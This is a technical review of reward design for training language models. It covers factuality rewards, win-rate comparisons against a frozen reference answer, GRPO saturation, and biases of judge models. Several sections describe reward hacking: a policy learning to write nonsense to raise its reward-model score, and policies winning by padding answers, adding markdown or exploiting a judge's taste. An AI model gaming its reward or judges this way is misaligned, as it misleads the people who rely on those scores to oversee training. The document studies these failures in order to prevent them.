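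### Counting only supported claims

The simplest fix is to count only the claims that pass the fact check, as Chen and colleagues do in the detail term of *Learning to Reason for Factuality*. False claims then add nothing to the reward, but true claims still add to it even if they don't answer the question.

A count of supported claims needs a target too. Many evaluations use a fixed number K, and score an answer with S supported claims as min(S/K, 1). This score is called recall, although it doesn't check whether the answer covers the right facts. The choice of K is somewhat arbitrary. Amatya and colleagues set it to the median number of claims in a pool of models' answers, and found that changing the pool could shift the combined score for precision and recall by more than 0.1, even though the scored answers stayed the same.

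Even a plain count of claims can help when it is combined with a reward for the share of claims that are supported. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model with the supported share as the reward, then repeated the run with an added reward for the number of claims. With the added reward, recall on LongFact rose from 0.41 to 0.65, while precision (the share of claims with support) fell only from 0.78 to 0.76. The rate at which a judge preferred the trained model to the starting model rose from 30 to 70 per cent. On biographies, the supported share fell further, from 57.6 to 53.9 per cent, but stayed above the 48.7 per cent measured before training.

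These results are much better than those of the claim-count ratio in Wang and colleagues' study. A likely reason is that the accuracy terms differ. When the term is the share of claims that are accurate, one more uncertain claim changes the reward only slightly, but under an all-or-nothing rule the model can lose the whole reward over that claim. The models, data and exact count rewards also differ, so this comparison is only suggestive.

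Another approach edits the original model's answers instead of setting a target number of claims. Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Only Say What You Know*, use a fact check to label each step of a model's reasoning as reliable or unreliable. GPT-5 then revises the model's answer to depend only on the reliable steps, without adding anything new. These revisions raised the average factuality score in a sample of 1,000 answers from 67.8 to 79.8 per cent. The model then learns by imitation to produce both the labels and the revised answers.

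On five tests that combine precision and recall, this raised Qwen3-4B's average score from 60.6 to 63.2, and further training against a stronger model's predictions raised it to 66.1. Reinforcement learning gave 59.9 with a supported-share reward and 59.7 with the all-or-nothing reward of Chen, Asai and colleagues. For Llama-3.1-8B, both of those rewards raised the score from 61.5 to about 68, while imitation raised it to 71.8.

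### A checklist of what the base model knows

Li and colleagues, who work at Baidu, replaced the count with a list of specific facts. They wanted the policy to state more of what the model already knows, without going beyond it. Their main runs start from a raw pretrained model, Qwen2.5-14B, and before training they prepare a checklist for each prompt:

1. The base model writes eight answers at a high temperature, a setting that makes its choices more varied.
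2. A smaller model extracts the claims from all eight answers.
3. A verifier compares each claim with ten passages from Wikipedia and labels it supported, refuted or undecided.
4. The program keeps the supported claims and removes duplicates and unimportant items.

For the 14-billion-parameter model, this left about 11 checklist items per prompt out of an average of 38 true claims. A copy of the base model, called the truthfulness model, is trained on both the supported and the refuted claims to estimate how likely a claim is to be true without looking anything up.

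During training, a verifier marks each checklist item as consistent with the policy's answer, contradicted by it or missing from it. The reward has three factual terms:

- **Recall:** consistent items divided by all items on the list.
- **Precision:** consistent items divided by consistent and contradicted items.
- **Truth:** the average truthfulness score of all claims in the answer, including those that are not on the list.

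The best-performing version weighted recall and precision at ¼ each and truth at ½, with smaller terms for general quality, format and excessive length.

Suppose the checklist has 11 items, and an answer gets 6 right, contradicts 1 and omits 4. Recall is 0.55 and precision is 0.86. If the answer makes 12 claims with an average truth score of 0.8, the factual reward is 0.75. Adding a false claim that is not on the checklist, with a truth score of 0.2, lowers the reward by 0.02. Adding a missing checklist fact with a truth score of 0.9 raises it by 0.03. A claim-count ratio would change by the same amount in both cases.

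The terms counteract each other's side effects, as Li and colleagues showed by varying the terms' weights in training. In the table, LongWiki is a test with questions based on Wikipedia articles, and the win rate is against the base model.

| Reward | FActScore | LongWiki recall | LongWiki precision | LongFact win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 46.8% | 0.66 | 0.44 | – |
| Recall and precision only | 48.8% | 0.68 | 0.42 | 95.0% |
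| Truth only | 69.6% | 0.37 | 0.72 | 36.8% |
| All three | 61.2% | 0.68 | 0.55 | 94.6% |

Training on truth alone gave the most accurate claims but reduced recall by almost half, much as answers shrank in Wang and colleagues' study. Training on the checklist terms alone kept recall high but hardly improved accuracy. Training on all three terms made both measures at least as good as the base model's.

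The method also worked with an instruction-tuned model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Its FActScore rose from 61.1 to 65.0 per cent, and its recall on LongFact rose from 0.41 to 0.69 with slightly better precision. Preparing the data took about 20 hours, but the reward then required no searches, so a training step took 212 seconds, compared with 1,141 for a reward that checked every claim by search.

Some of these gains are less impressive than they look. Li and colleagues used the same verifier model and the same copy of Wikipedia to build the checklists and to score the biographies. The high win rates partly reflect length, since responses grew from about 100 to 700 tokens during training and the judge's criteria included comprehensiveness. The most informative comparison is with the plain claim count, which they tried on a model that had already learned from another model's answers. The checklist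 method did slightly better on most measures: 0.67 against 0.65 for recall on LongFact, 0.78 against 0.76 for precision, and 55.7 against 53.9 per cent on biographies. The plain count therefore achieved most of the improvement in recall.

### The ceiling that a checklist sets

A fact reaches the checklist only if the base model mentions it in at least one of eight answers. If the model mentions a fact in 20 per cent of its answers, the chance that at least one of the eight includes it is 83 per cent. The chance falls to 34 per cent for a fact mentioned in 5 per cent of answers, and to 8 per cent for a fact mentioned in 1 per cent.

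Reinforcement learning may be good at bringing out facts that the model rarely states. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) finds that a model often contains a fact even when it answers wrongly. The correct answer may just have a low probability, and training can make it reliable by rewarding the rare attempts that get it right. A checklist from eight samples will miss many of these facts, so the recall term gives no credit for learning to state them.

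Verification shortens the checklist further. In the prompts based on Wikipedia articles, the verifier left about 32 per cent of the 14-billion-parameter model's claims undecided, and these could not enter the checklist even if they were true. Li and colleagues also tried a version of the truth term that scored only claims outside the checklist. It did slightly worse on most measures, which they attribute partly to gaps in the checklists.

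The policy can still state true claims that are not on the list, and the truth term will reward them if the truthfulness model scores them highly. But that model is also a copy of the base model, and it got about one claim in six wrong on a balanced test. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the base model's knowledge may be incomplete or wrong. They accept this limit because they want the model to express what it already knows, not to learn new facts.

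A checklist built from outside sources doesn't have this ceiling. In *Reinforced Informativeness Optimization for Long-Form Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026) extract facts from web pages, merge them into a checklist and reward the policy for the share of it that an answer covers. The reward shrinks as the answer grows past a set length. On LongFact, the trained model covered 72.8 per cent of the expected facts, compared with 49.6 per cent for direct prompting with the same kind of retrieved documents.

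That design suits a model that can read the web pages while it answers. A model working from memory would get a checklist full of facts it never learned, and could cover them only by guessing. Limiting the list to claims the base model has shown it can produce avoids that incentive, but it also imposes the ceiling.

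## When the comparison stops giving a signal

If training works, the policy improves while the frozen model stays the same, so a comparison that starts out even becomes one-sided. Under GRPO, the policy learns very little from one-sided comparisons. The same problem arises when the reference answer is so good that the policy almost never beats it.

### How often every answer gets the same reward

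Suppose a win earns 1 and a loss earns 0, and each of the policy's answers to a prompt has the same chance p of winning. If the program samples G answers independently, all of them win with probability p^G and all of them lose with probability (1 − p)^G. The chance that the whole group gets the same reward is therefore:

P(same reward) = p^G + (1 − p)^G

| Chance of winning | 4 answers | 8 answers | 64 answers |
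|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 12.5% | 0.8% | under 0.1% |
| 0.90 | 66% | 43% | 0.1% |
| 0.95 | 81% | 66% | 3.8% |
| 0.99 | 96% | 92% | 53% |

The formula is symmetric, so a policy that wins 10 per cent of the time has as many uniform groups as one that wins 90 per cent. Larger groups are uniform less often, but each extra answer requires more computing time and another judgment.

The table understates the problem when win rates differ between prompts. Suppose the policy wins 99 per cent of the time on half the prompts and 81 per cent on the other half. The average is 90 per cent, but with eight answers per prompt, 55 per cent of groups are uniform, compared with 43 per cent if the win rate were 90 per cent on every prompt.

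When every answer in a group gets the same reward, the reward contributes nothing to the policy update, so only the KL penalty, if there is one, acts on that group. *DAPO* (2025), which introduced a widely used variant of GRPO for mathematics, notes that having fewer prompts contribute to each batch makes updates smaller and noisier. In its training run, the number of prompts that the model answered correctly every time kept rising.

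He, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization*, trained Qwen2.5 models of several sizes on mathematics problems with right-or-wrong rewards and found that 28 to 45 per cent of groups were uniform. The problem wasn't visible in the loss or accuracy curves. Across 245 training runs, the share of uniform groups early in training accounted for 62 per cent of the variation in final accuracy. Uniform groups may not have caused all of that variation, because the runs also differed in model size, problem difficulty and group size, which can affect accuracy in other ways.

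Scores from a judge can saturate too. In *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on open-ended tasks, with a judge that scored answers against written criteria. On 100 fixed prompts, 27 to 32 per cent of groups had identical rewards at checkpoints up to step 800, and 44 per cent did at step 1,000. Both studies show that saturation is common under GRPO, but neither used a frozen opponent, so they don't show how quickly a win-rate reward saturates.

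When winning is only one term in the reward, the policy can still learn from a group of answers that all win or all lose, because the other terms, such as accuracy in the factuality reward of Chen and colleagues, can still differ between answers. In their reward, the win term is only a guardrail, so losing its signal is fine when all the answers win. It is more worrying when they all lose, because the term then no longer pushes the policy back towards useful answers.

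### One loss among eight answers

Just before a group saturates, it contains a single loss. With seven wins and one loss, the average reward is 0.875 and the standard deviation is 0.33. The loss gets an advantage of −2.65 and each win gets 0.38, compared with −1 and 1 in an evenly split group. In a group of G answers, a single loss gets −√(G − 1), which is −7.9 for 64 answers.

Part of this extra weight is reasonable, since a rare loss is informative if it is real, but dividing by the standard deviation increases it further. Without the division, the lone loss would get −0.875, which is 1.75 times what a loss gets in an evenly split group. The division raises that ratio to 2.65.

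As real losses become rarer, mistakes make up a larger share of the recorded losses. Suppose the judge gives the wrong verdict 3 per cent of the time. If the policy's answers are better than the reference half the time, 3 per cent of recorded losses are mistaken. If they are better 99 per cent of the time, that share rises to 75 per cent. Random mistakes mostly add noise, which averages out over many prompts, but consistent mistakes do not average out. If the judge tends to reject answers that contain a table, for example, then near saturation the main thing the policy learns from the comparison may be to avoid tables.

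*RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that, after the division, the minimum noise in a prompt's update is inversely proportional to the variance of its rewards. A 0/1 reward with win rate p has variance p(1 − p), so, other things being equal, this minimum is about 25 times as high at a 99 per cent win rate as at 50 per cent.

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) tested training without the division. Removing it improved results when the rewards were noisy scores on a continuous scale, but made little difference on mathematics, where the 0/1 rewards were exact. A judge's verdicts are 0/1 but noisy, so they fall between the two cases. Given the arithmetic above, leaving out the division is probably safer once the policy wins most comparisons.

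### Where the sigmoid and the claim ratio go flat

A sigmoid reward never gives exactly the same value to two different scores, but it comes close. Its slope is σ(1 − σ), which shows how much the reward rises for a small increase in the policy's score:

- At equal scores, the slope is 0.25.
- At a gap of 3 points, it is 0.045.
- At a gap of 5 points, it is 0.007.

The slopes are the same whether the policy is ahead or behind.

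Under GRPO, however, dividing by the standard deviation largely cancels this flattening. Suppose four answers lead the reference by 5.0, 5.2, 5.4 and 5.6 points. Their sigmoid rewards all lie between 0.993 and 0.997, about one forty-eighth of the spread that the same scores would have if the leads ran from 0 to 0.6. But the division stretches this small spread back to the usual size:

| Lead over the reference | 5.0 | 5.2 | 5.4 | 5.6 |
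|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage from raw scores | −1.34 | −0.45 | 0.45 | 1.34 |
| Advantage from sigmoid rewards | −1.43 | −0.35 | 0.53 | 1.25 |

The policy therefore keeps learning from tiny differences between very high scores, whether or not those differences mean anything. This may be one reason the sigmoid reward of Fu and colleagues had less effect under GRPO than under PPO, since their version of GRPO includes the division. They attribute the gap to the sigmoid mainly stabilising PPO's prediction network, and both explanations may be true.

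The capped claim-count ratio is flat only when an answer's claim count matches or exceeds the frozen model's. This is less of a defect than a saturated win-rate reward, because the ratio is meant to stop answers from shrinking, and it gives a signal again as soon as some answers fall below the frozen model's count.

Near the cap, though, the advantage can stop reflecting how far an answer falls short. Suppose three of four answers reach the cap and one doesn't. If the ratio is the only part of the reward that differs between them, the one that falls short gets an advantage of −1.73 whether it is missing one claim or ten, because the standard deviation grows in proportion to the shortfall. Without dividing by the standard deviation, missing ten claims would count ten times as much as missing one.

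### A reference that is too strong

Using a harder reference can delay saturation, but it can also move the problem to the start of training. If the reference is the best of 30 answers from the starting model, a new answer from the same model has a 1 in 31 chance of outscoring it under the reward model used to select it. With a 0/1 reward and eight answers per prompt, about 77 per cent of groups would contain only losses.

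If the policy sometimes beats a strong reference, training can make those wins more common, which reduces the problem of missing signal. Prompts on which the policy never wins are more dangerous, because the reward doesn't show which losing answers came closest to winning. With a weak reference, every improvement in the policy makes saturation worse.

A graded reward works better with a strong reference. In the experiments by Xu and colleagues, the best of 30 was the most effective reference. Their win-probability reward can still distinguish a narrow loss from a heavy one, and PPO doesn't need rewards to differ within a group. They argue that a good reference lets the policy go from worse than the reference to better than it, whereas a policy that is already better than a weak reference can only extend its lead.

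Even a graded reward can start where its curve is nearly flat. Fu and colleagues tried a steeper sigmoid shifted three points to the right, which has the same effect as using a reference that scores three points higher. At a score difference of zero, its slope is only about 0.0004. The policy improved more slowly at first, and reward hacking followed later in the run. This is direct evidence from training, but because the sigmoid was also steeper, it is hard to tell how much the shift alone contributed.

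### Evidence from ranking models

The largest study of how an opponent's strength affects comparisons comes from evaluation, where many leaderboards save money by comparing every model with a single fixed opponent instead of with each other. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) had five judges compare every pair of 22 models on 750 prompts, for a total of about 866,000 judgments. They then checked how closely comparisons against each possible opponent reproduced the full ranking.

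Mid-level models made the best opponents. The strongest model, OpenAI's o3, beat all the others on roughly 500 of the 750 prompts, so two-thirds of the comparisons with it gave no information about how the others ranked. With DeepSeek-V3 as judge, the ranking based on comparisons with o3 had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the full ranking (where 1 means an identical order). The correlation was 0.83 when the opponent was the weak Llama 4 Maverick and 0.96 when it was the mid-level Gemma 3 27B.

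Don-Yehiya and colleagues call a prompt informative about two models if the models get different verdicts against the opponent. With o3 as the opponent, 45 per cent of prompts were informative. With o3 Mini, 61 per cent were, the highest share for any of the 22 opponents. They calculate that detecting a small difference between two models, with one winning 55 per cent of the informative prompts, takes 617 informative prompts. With o3 as the opponent, getting that many would take 1,372 prompts in total, almost twice as many as the test contains.

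Applying this to training is an inference, because the study trained no models, but the arithmetic is similar. If a policy beats the reference with probability p, two of its answers get different 0/1 verdicts with probability 2p(1 − p). That is 50 per cent when the policy wins half the time, 18 per cent when it wins 90 per cent of the time and 2 per cent when it wins 99 per cent. The study's measured figures can exceed 50 per cent because its judges used five levels of verdict. Answers from one policy probably also resemble each other more than answers from 22 different models do, so saturation could come sooner in training than on a leaderboard.

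Xu and colleagues got their best results with a strong reference, which suggests that a good opponent for ranking models need not be the best one for training, particularly when the reward is graded. The right opponent may instead depend on the models being compared. Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend a stronger opponent for stronger models, which in training would mean replacing the frozen model as the policy improves.

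### Why a flat reward can be a safeguard

Flattening the reward can limit the damage when a reward model's scores are unreliable. If the reward levels off once an answer scores well above the reference, the policy gains little by pushing a faulty score higher.

Fu and colleagues found signs of this unreliability. The reward model's predicted chance of beating the reference matched the win rate according to a separate judge, DeepSeek-V3, until the predicted chance rose above about 0.8. They conclude that a reward should have an upper limit, rise quickly at first and then level off.

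They tested this by training Gemma2-2B, a small open model from Google, using PPO with several versions of the reward. The table shows how often DeepSeek-V3 picked each trained model's answers over the starting model's on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length.

| Reward | Win rate after one pass through the data |
|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.1% |
| Log-sigmoid of the gap to a high reference score | 47.6% |
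| Score from an average of five reward models | 60.7% |
| Raw score rescaled between its running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| Sigmoid of the gap to the reference | 70.8% |

The policy trained on the raw score learned to write nonsense. When a user asked for slides about chip design in aerospace, it strung together technical and cosmic-sounding phrases. Capping the raw score also reduced reward hacking.

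The rescaled score has no flat region and did nearly as well, so the table alone doesn't prove that levelling off causes the improvement. Stronger evidence comes from a second pass through the data, when the win rate fell for the rescaled score and the averaged reward models but held up for the sigmoid. People broadly agreed with the automatic judging. On 200 comparisons from a later experiment with a different judge, two of the study's authors preferred the trained policy 70 and 71.5 per cent of the time, while that judge preferred it 68.5 per cent of the time.

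The benefit depended on the model and the training method. With PPO, the sigmoid prevented a collapse in Gemma2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, but Qwen3-4B-Base did not collapse even with the raw score. With GRPO, Llama's win rate under the raw score fell from about 68 to 52 per cent while its reward kept rising. With the sigmoid, the win rate fell more slowly and ended near 62 per cent. For Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO, the raw score did slightly better, with a win rate of about 84 per cent against 81 for the sigmoid. Fu and colleagues say that the sigmoid does little to raise the best win rate in a run. Its main advantage is that the win rate stays high for longer, so exactly when developers stop training matters less.

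The protection also starts late. At a predicted chance of 0.8, which corresponds to a lead of 1.4 points, the slope is 0.16, almost two-thirds of its maximum. The policy therefore still has a considerable incentive to raise its score where the score has begun to mislead.

An earlier method puts the bend in the curve higher up. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, used the logarithm of the sigmoid:

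reward = log σ(r(y) − r_ref)

For helpfulness, r_ref is the 85th percentile of the scores of the starting model's own answers to the same prompt, estimated from samples of 64 answers. Most answers therefore begin below the reference. The log-sigmoid is flat only above the reference, so it still rewards improvement in answers far below it, where an ordinary sigmoid would be nearly flat. The log-sigmoid's slope is 0.99 at 5 points below the reference, 0.5 at equal scores and 0.007 at 5 points above.

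In their example, one answer has a 99 per cent chance of beating the reference and another has a 99.9 per cent chance. With a KL weight of 1, training to the optimum on raw scores would multiply the second answer's probability relative to the first by ten. With the log-sigmoid, which is nearly flat at these scores, the factor is only 1.01. A person would probably see little difference between the answers, and a reward model can hardly be trusted to detect one.

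In experiments with a small version of Google's PaLM 2, the log-sigmoid gave higher win rates than the raw score at every distance from the starting model. The policy also relied less on formatting answers as lists and telling users to consult a professional, both of which the reward model favoured. Subtracting the reference score without the log-sigmoid made no difference, and using the log-sigmoid with a fixed reference of zero gave worse results than the raw score. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues explain that the reward saturates too early if the reference is too low, and stays almost the same as the raw score, giving no protection, if the reference is too high.

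These results conflict with those of Fu and colleagues, who measured 47.6 per cent for the same transformation, below the starting model's 50. The models, data and KL weights differed, so it is unclear which difference mattered. One possible reason for the low score is that the log-sigmoid has no lower limit, so very bad answers can still produce the extreme rewards that make PPO unstable.

Xu and colleagues make a similar argument for levelling off, but theirs concerns how the update is divided among prompts. When the policy already beats the reference easily on one prompt, the flat curve weakens the signal from that prompt, so prompts where the two are close contribute more to the update. Their 70-billion-parameter model scored 52.3 overall on internal tests, compared with 50.9 for ordinary PPO, and did better on six of eight public benchmarks. They attribute part of the gain to reduced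 reward hacking. But they also replaced the reward model with a judge that compares answers in pairs, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the curve. Under GRPO, dividing by the standard deviation would undo much of the shift toward close prompts.

The case for flattening is therefore strongest for PPO with an unreliable reward model. A 0/1 win reward already removes the incentive to win by a larger margin, but it introduces the noisy lone losses described above.

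### Dropping or reusing saturated prompts

The simplest response is to skip groups in which every answer gets the same reward. *DAPO* does this with dynamic sampling, which generates answers to more prompts than the batch needs, discards these groups and continues until the batch is full. With dynamic sampling, the model reached the same performance in fewer training steps.

As the policy improves, the program has to generate more groups for each one it keeps. With eight answers per prompt and a 99 per cent win rate, it would generate about 13. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) analyses a different approach, in which the program keeps sampling answers to one prompt until it has both a success and a failure. The expected number of answers is 1/(p(1 − p)) − 1, where p is the win rate. This is 3 at a win rate of 50 per cent, 10 at 90 per cent and 100 at 99 per cent. The paper also warns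 that published step counts usually leave out the discarded samples, so a run can take several times as much computation as it appears to.

Skipping groups also changes which prompts the policy trains on. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that skipping concentrates training on prompts of medium difficulty, and proposes sampling more answers to hard prompts instead. In *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025), dynamic sampling hindered further improvement after accuracy peaked at around step 75. With a win-rate reward, the prompts that remain near the end of training would include many that the judge had got wrong. Dynamic sampling can also miss saturation in one term of a combined reward, because a group passes the filter if any other term differs between its answers.

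Another approach adds made-up rewards to a uniform group so that the advantages are no longer zero. When He and colleagues did this, without generating any extra answers, the share of uniform groups fell to between 11 and 18 per cent and accuracy rose by 4 to 6 percentage points. Yang, Wang and colleagues had less success with a similar method in *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026). They trained only on mathematics problems that the starting model had solved in eight out of eight attempts, and added rewards of zero to each uniform group. This helped a 1.7-billion-parameter model, but a 4-billion-parameter model did worse than with plain GRPO in all five versions they tried.

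The different training problems may explain the conflict. He and colleagues used problems of intermediate difficulty, so many of their uniform groups would have contained only wrong answers, and the made-up rewards pushed the policy away from those. When every answer is right, the same method reinforces them all equally, whether or not some are better. With a win-rate reward, it would reinforce every answer that beat the frozen model, including those that won by exploiting the judge.

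Yang and colleagues got better results by adding real failures. They prompted the policy to solve some problems incorrectly and put two of these answers in each group of eight. The average score on eight benchmarks rose from 28.9 with plain GRPO to 31.5 for the smaller model, and from 38.7 to 41.2 for the larger one. Changing only the final answer of a correct solution lowered both averages below those of plain GRPO, so the failed reasoning seems to matter. It is uncertain whether this would work for open-ended answers, where a deliberately bad answer may differ from a good one too obviously for the policy to learn much.

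When every answer in a group fails, *Improving Sampling Efficiency in RLVR through Adaptive Rollout and Response Reuse* (2025) replaces one of them with a past correct answer to the same prompt. This could work well with a frozen opponent. The stored reference answer doesn't change, so an answer that beat it earlier in the run still counts as a win.

The right remedy depends on why a group's scores are uniform. Chen, Jiang and colleagues compare the answers' wording and meaning to check whether they are nearly identical. If so, they leave the group out of the update. If the answers differ but the scores don't, they treat the scoring criteria as the problem and save the group for training better criteria. In a win-rate reward, the equivalent of outdated criteria is a reference answer that every new answer beats. Sampling more answers won't fix that, but a stronger reference or a judge that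 grades the margin of victory might.

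## How the frozen model's flaws distort the comparison

"Better than the reference" describes a difference between two answers, so its meaning changes with the reference. A simple model of what a judge responds to is:

observed lead = [q(y) − q(y_ref)] + [t(y) − t(y_ref)] + noise

Here q is an answer's quality, t is the judge's bias toward features unrelated to quality, such as length, and the noise comes from random sampling of the answers and the verdict. Designers want the policy to raise q(y), but a poor reference answer or a change toward a style the judge favors increases the policy's lead just as well. A KL penalty also passes on the frozen model's flaws, but through that model's probabilities.

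### Easy wins on some prompts and hidden losses on others

Where the frozen model wrote a bad answer, as MiMo-7B often did in biographies, a mediocre answer wins. Where it wrote an excellent one, the policy can improve a great deal and still lose. An average over both kinds of prompt can therefore mislead. Suppose half the prompts ask for biographies and half ask about a supplied document (the figures are invented):

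| Prompt | True claims, frozen model | True claims, trained policy | Policy's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biography | 20% | 30% | 90% |
| Document question | 90% | 60% | 25% |
| Average | 55% | 45% | 57.5% |

The policy wins most comparisons even though its answers have become less accurate overall. A win rate doesn't measure how much better or worse each answer is, so a 10-point gain on biographies can hide a 30-point loss on documents.

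GRPO doesn't reward this trade directly, because it compares answers only with others to the same prompt. Document answers get worse as a side effect, for example if training on biographies encourages confident guessing and the habit spreads. While the policy still wins a quarter of the document comparisons, the reward can correct this, since only about 10 per cent of groups of eight answers would be all wins or all losses and so give no reward signal. If that win rate fell to 2 per cent, 85 per cent of the groups would contain only losses. The average win rate would still be above 50 per cent if the policy won 99 per cent of the biography comparisons.

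Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, measured a similar pattern outside training. Eight models played the doctor in simulated consultations, and each then ranked all eight transcripts without knowing which model had written them. Qwen 3.5 122B ranked its own transcripts above its competitors' 72.6 per cent of the time when it saw two turns of the conversation, but only 29.9 per cent of the time when it saw eight. Its average over the four lengths tested was almost exactly 50 per cent. The full panel ranked it first at two turns and last at eight. Chen and colleagues' factuality model, after training, showed a smaller spread than this across question sets.

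The easiest remedy is to report win rates separately for each type of prompt. Designers can also replace the frozen model's worst answers with human-written ones, but these have flaws too. According to *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), judges that rely only on reference answers give low scores to correct answers that the references omit, while judges without any reference tend to score wrong answers too highly.

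Another option is an absolute check, which scores each answer on its own. *SoK* (2026), a review of methods for grading legal answers, finds that a rubric written for the specific task does the most to align automatic grades with human ones. But it also finds that no rubric judge yet withstands manipulation, and that pairwise comparison recovered attorneys' rankings of answers better than rubric scores did. These findings favour combining an absolute check with pairwise comparison, for instance by counting a win only if the answer also meets a minimum standard of accuracy, which must be one the policy can achieve.

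### Errors that both models make

The policy starts as a copy of the reference model, so it starts with the same factual errors. If both models give the same wrong date, the error cancels out of the comparison and doesn't lower the policy's reward. Correcting the date raises the reward only if the judge can identify the right one. A judge that makes the same error will count the correction as a mistake.

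Language models often make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. Two closely related Llama models did so 97 per cent of the time. Models from the same company agreed more on their errors, as did more accurate models, even from different companies.

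Kim and colleagues then graded models using another model's answers as the answer key. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same provider. It underrated more accurate models because it couldn't reward a right answer to a question it got wrong. A judge would also underrate a policy that became more accurate than the judge itself.

Stronger judges make fewer errors, but their remaining errors overlap more. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two answers. Each was right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

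Judges also favour their own writing. In a second experiment, Ansari and colleagues had the same eight models answer 620 questions from practising physicians and rank all eight answers to each. On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did. The gap ranged from 0.32 for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The judges were ranking the same answers, so differences in quality can't explain the gap. Removing the grading criteria left it about the same, at 1.26, and showing the judges which model wrote each answer reduced it only slightly. Physicians had not finished rating the answers, so the study can't show whose rankings were closest to expert opinion.

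Judge models also favor answers from related models. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, collected 9,312 comparisons from four families of open-weight models, with no judge rating its own output. Judges supported their own family's answers 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more than judges from other families did. The effect was smallest for Llama. *Play Favorites* (2025) had found family bias in GPT and Claude judges but none in Llama or Mistral judges, so the size of the effect seems to depend on the model and how it is measured.

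In a win-rate reward, both answers usually come from the same family, so a fixed family bonus cancels out, but a preference for familiar text may not. Awuni and colleagues found that judges assigned about twice the probability per token to text from their own family, and that accounting for this reduced the family effect by 61 per cent. If the judge is a copy of the frozen model, the frozen model's answers are likely to be the most familiar to it, and the policy's answers become less familiar as training changes the policy. The judge's preference could then unintentionally keep the policy slightly closer to the frozen model. None of these studies tested this in training.

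One remedy is to use a judge from another family, or a panel of judges. But a panel contains less independent evidence than its size suggests. Hossain and colleagues estimate the effective number of judges as:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Ten judges with a correlation of 0.21 are worth about 3.5 independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) puts its panel of nine at between 2.0 and 2.4.

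Mixing strong and weak judges makes their verdicts more independent, but not always more accurate. When Hossain and colleagues added five open-weight judges to six frontier ones, the effective number of independent judges doubled from 1.9 to 3.8. The mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5 per cent of the time, but GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 alone reached 93.3 per cent.

If every judge makes the same error, a vote among them can't reveal it. Finding it takes outside evidence, such as a search result or a human-written answer that experts have checked. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to estimate which mistakes the judges share.

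### Turning the judge's taste in style into reward

If the frozen model writes plain paragraphs and the judge favours bullet points, the policy can win more often just by adding bullet points to its answers. This would help little if the frozen model already used them. GRPO cancels the bonus once every answer in a group has bullet points, but by then the policy has learned to use them.

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) measured such preferences with pairs of answers that deserved a tie. In one set, the same content appeared in plain prose and in markdown, which formats headings, bold text and lists. In another, one version was about 2.8 times as long as the other. Each score below is the share of verdicts for the markdown or longer version minus the share for the other, so 0 means no preference.

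| Judge | Preference for markdown | Preference for length |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

People cared much less about formatting than most of the judges did. On 30 of the pairs, two human annotators chose markdown 57 per cent of the time on average, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it 73 to 97 per cent of the time. The direction of the length distortion also depends on the judge. With Llama 3.3 as the judge, padding an answer would help it beat a short reference answer, while Claude Sonnet 4 would slightly favour the shorter version.

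Newer judges may be less easily swayed than these. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, gave fifteen judges sets of factual answers, some with added clauses that sounded authoritative but said nothing. Several cheap models strongly preferred answers with these clauses. Claude Opus 4.8 showed almost no preference, although they tested it on only one set of 30 answers. GPT-4o-mini chose the elaborated version every time when the content was equal, but marked answers down for obvious filler. The policy would therefore gain most from padding that looks like substance.

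In Ansari and colleagues' study, the newer judges ranked answers that were twice as long 1.31 places higher on average. A longer medical answer may also be more complete, which weakens this result as evidence of bias.

Collecting more comparisons can't settle that question. Xu, Zeng and colleagues prove that comparisons reveal only the sum of an answer's quality and the judge's preference for its style. An answer with quality 4 and no style bonus has the same chance of winning as one with quality 3 and a bonus of 1. In their experiments, 26 times as many comparisons added no information about how much of the sum was quality and how much was style. Correcting for length without further evidence can do harm. On a set of news summaries where human raters tended to score longer ones higher, the method found 52 per cent of the best summaries without the correction and 43 per cent with it.

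If two versions of an answer have the same content but different lengths, a judge's preference between them must come from style. A frozen reference makes this easy to test before training, because designers can rewrite a sample of its stored answers in another length or format and check how often the judge prefers the new version. If the preference is strong, they can change the judge or compare the policy's answers with both versions.

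A few trusted human labels can also show whether a length correction is safe. With ten or more labelled pairs, Xu, Zeng and colleagues' test never wrongly switched the correction on in 6,000 trials. But it switched the correction on in only 34 to 59 per cent of the trials where length was misleading the judge.

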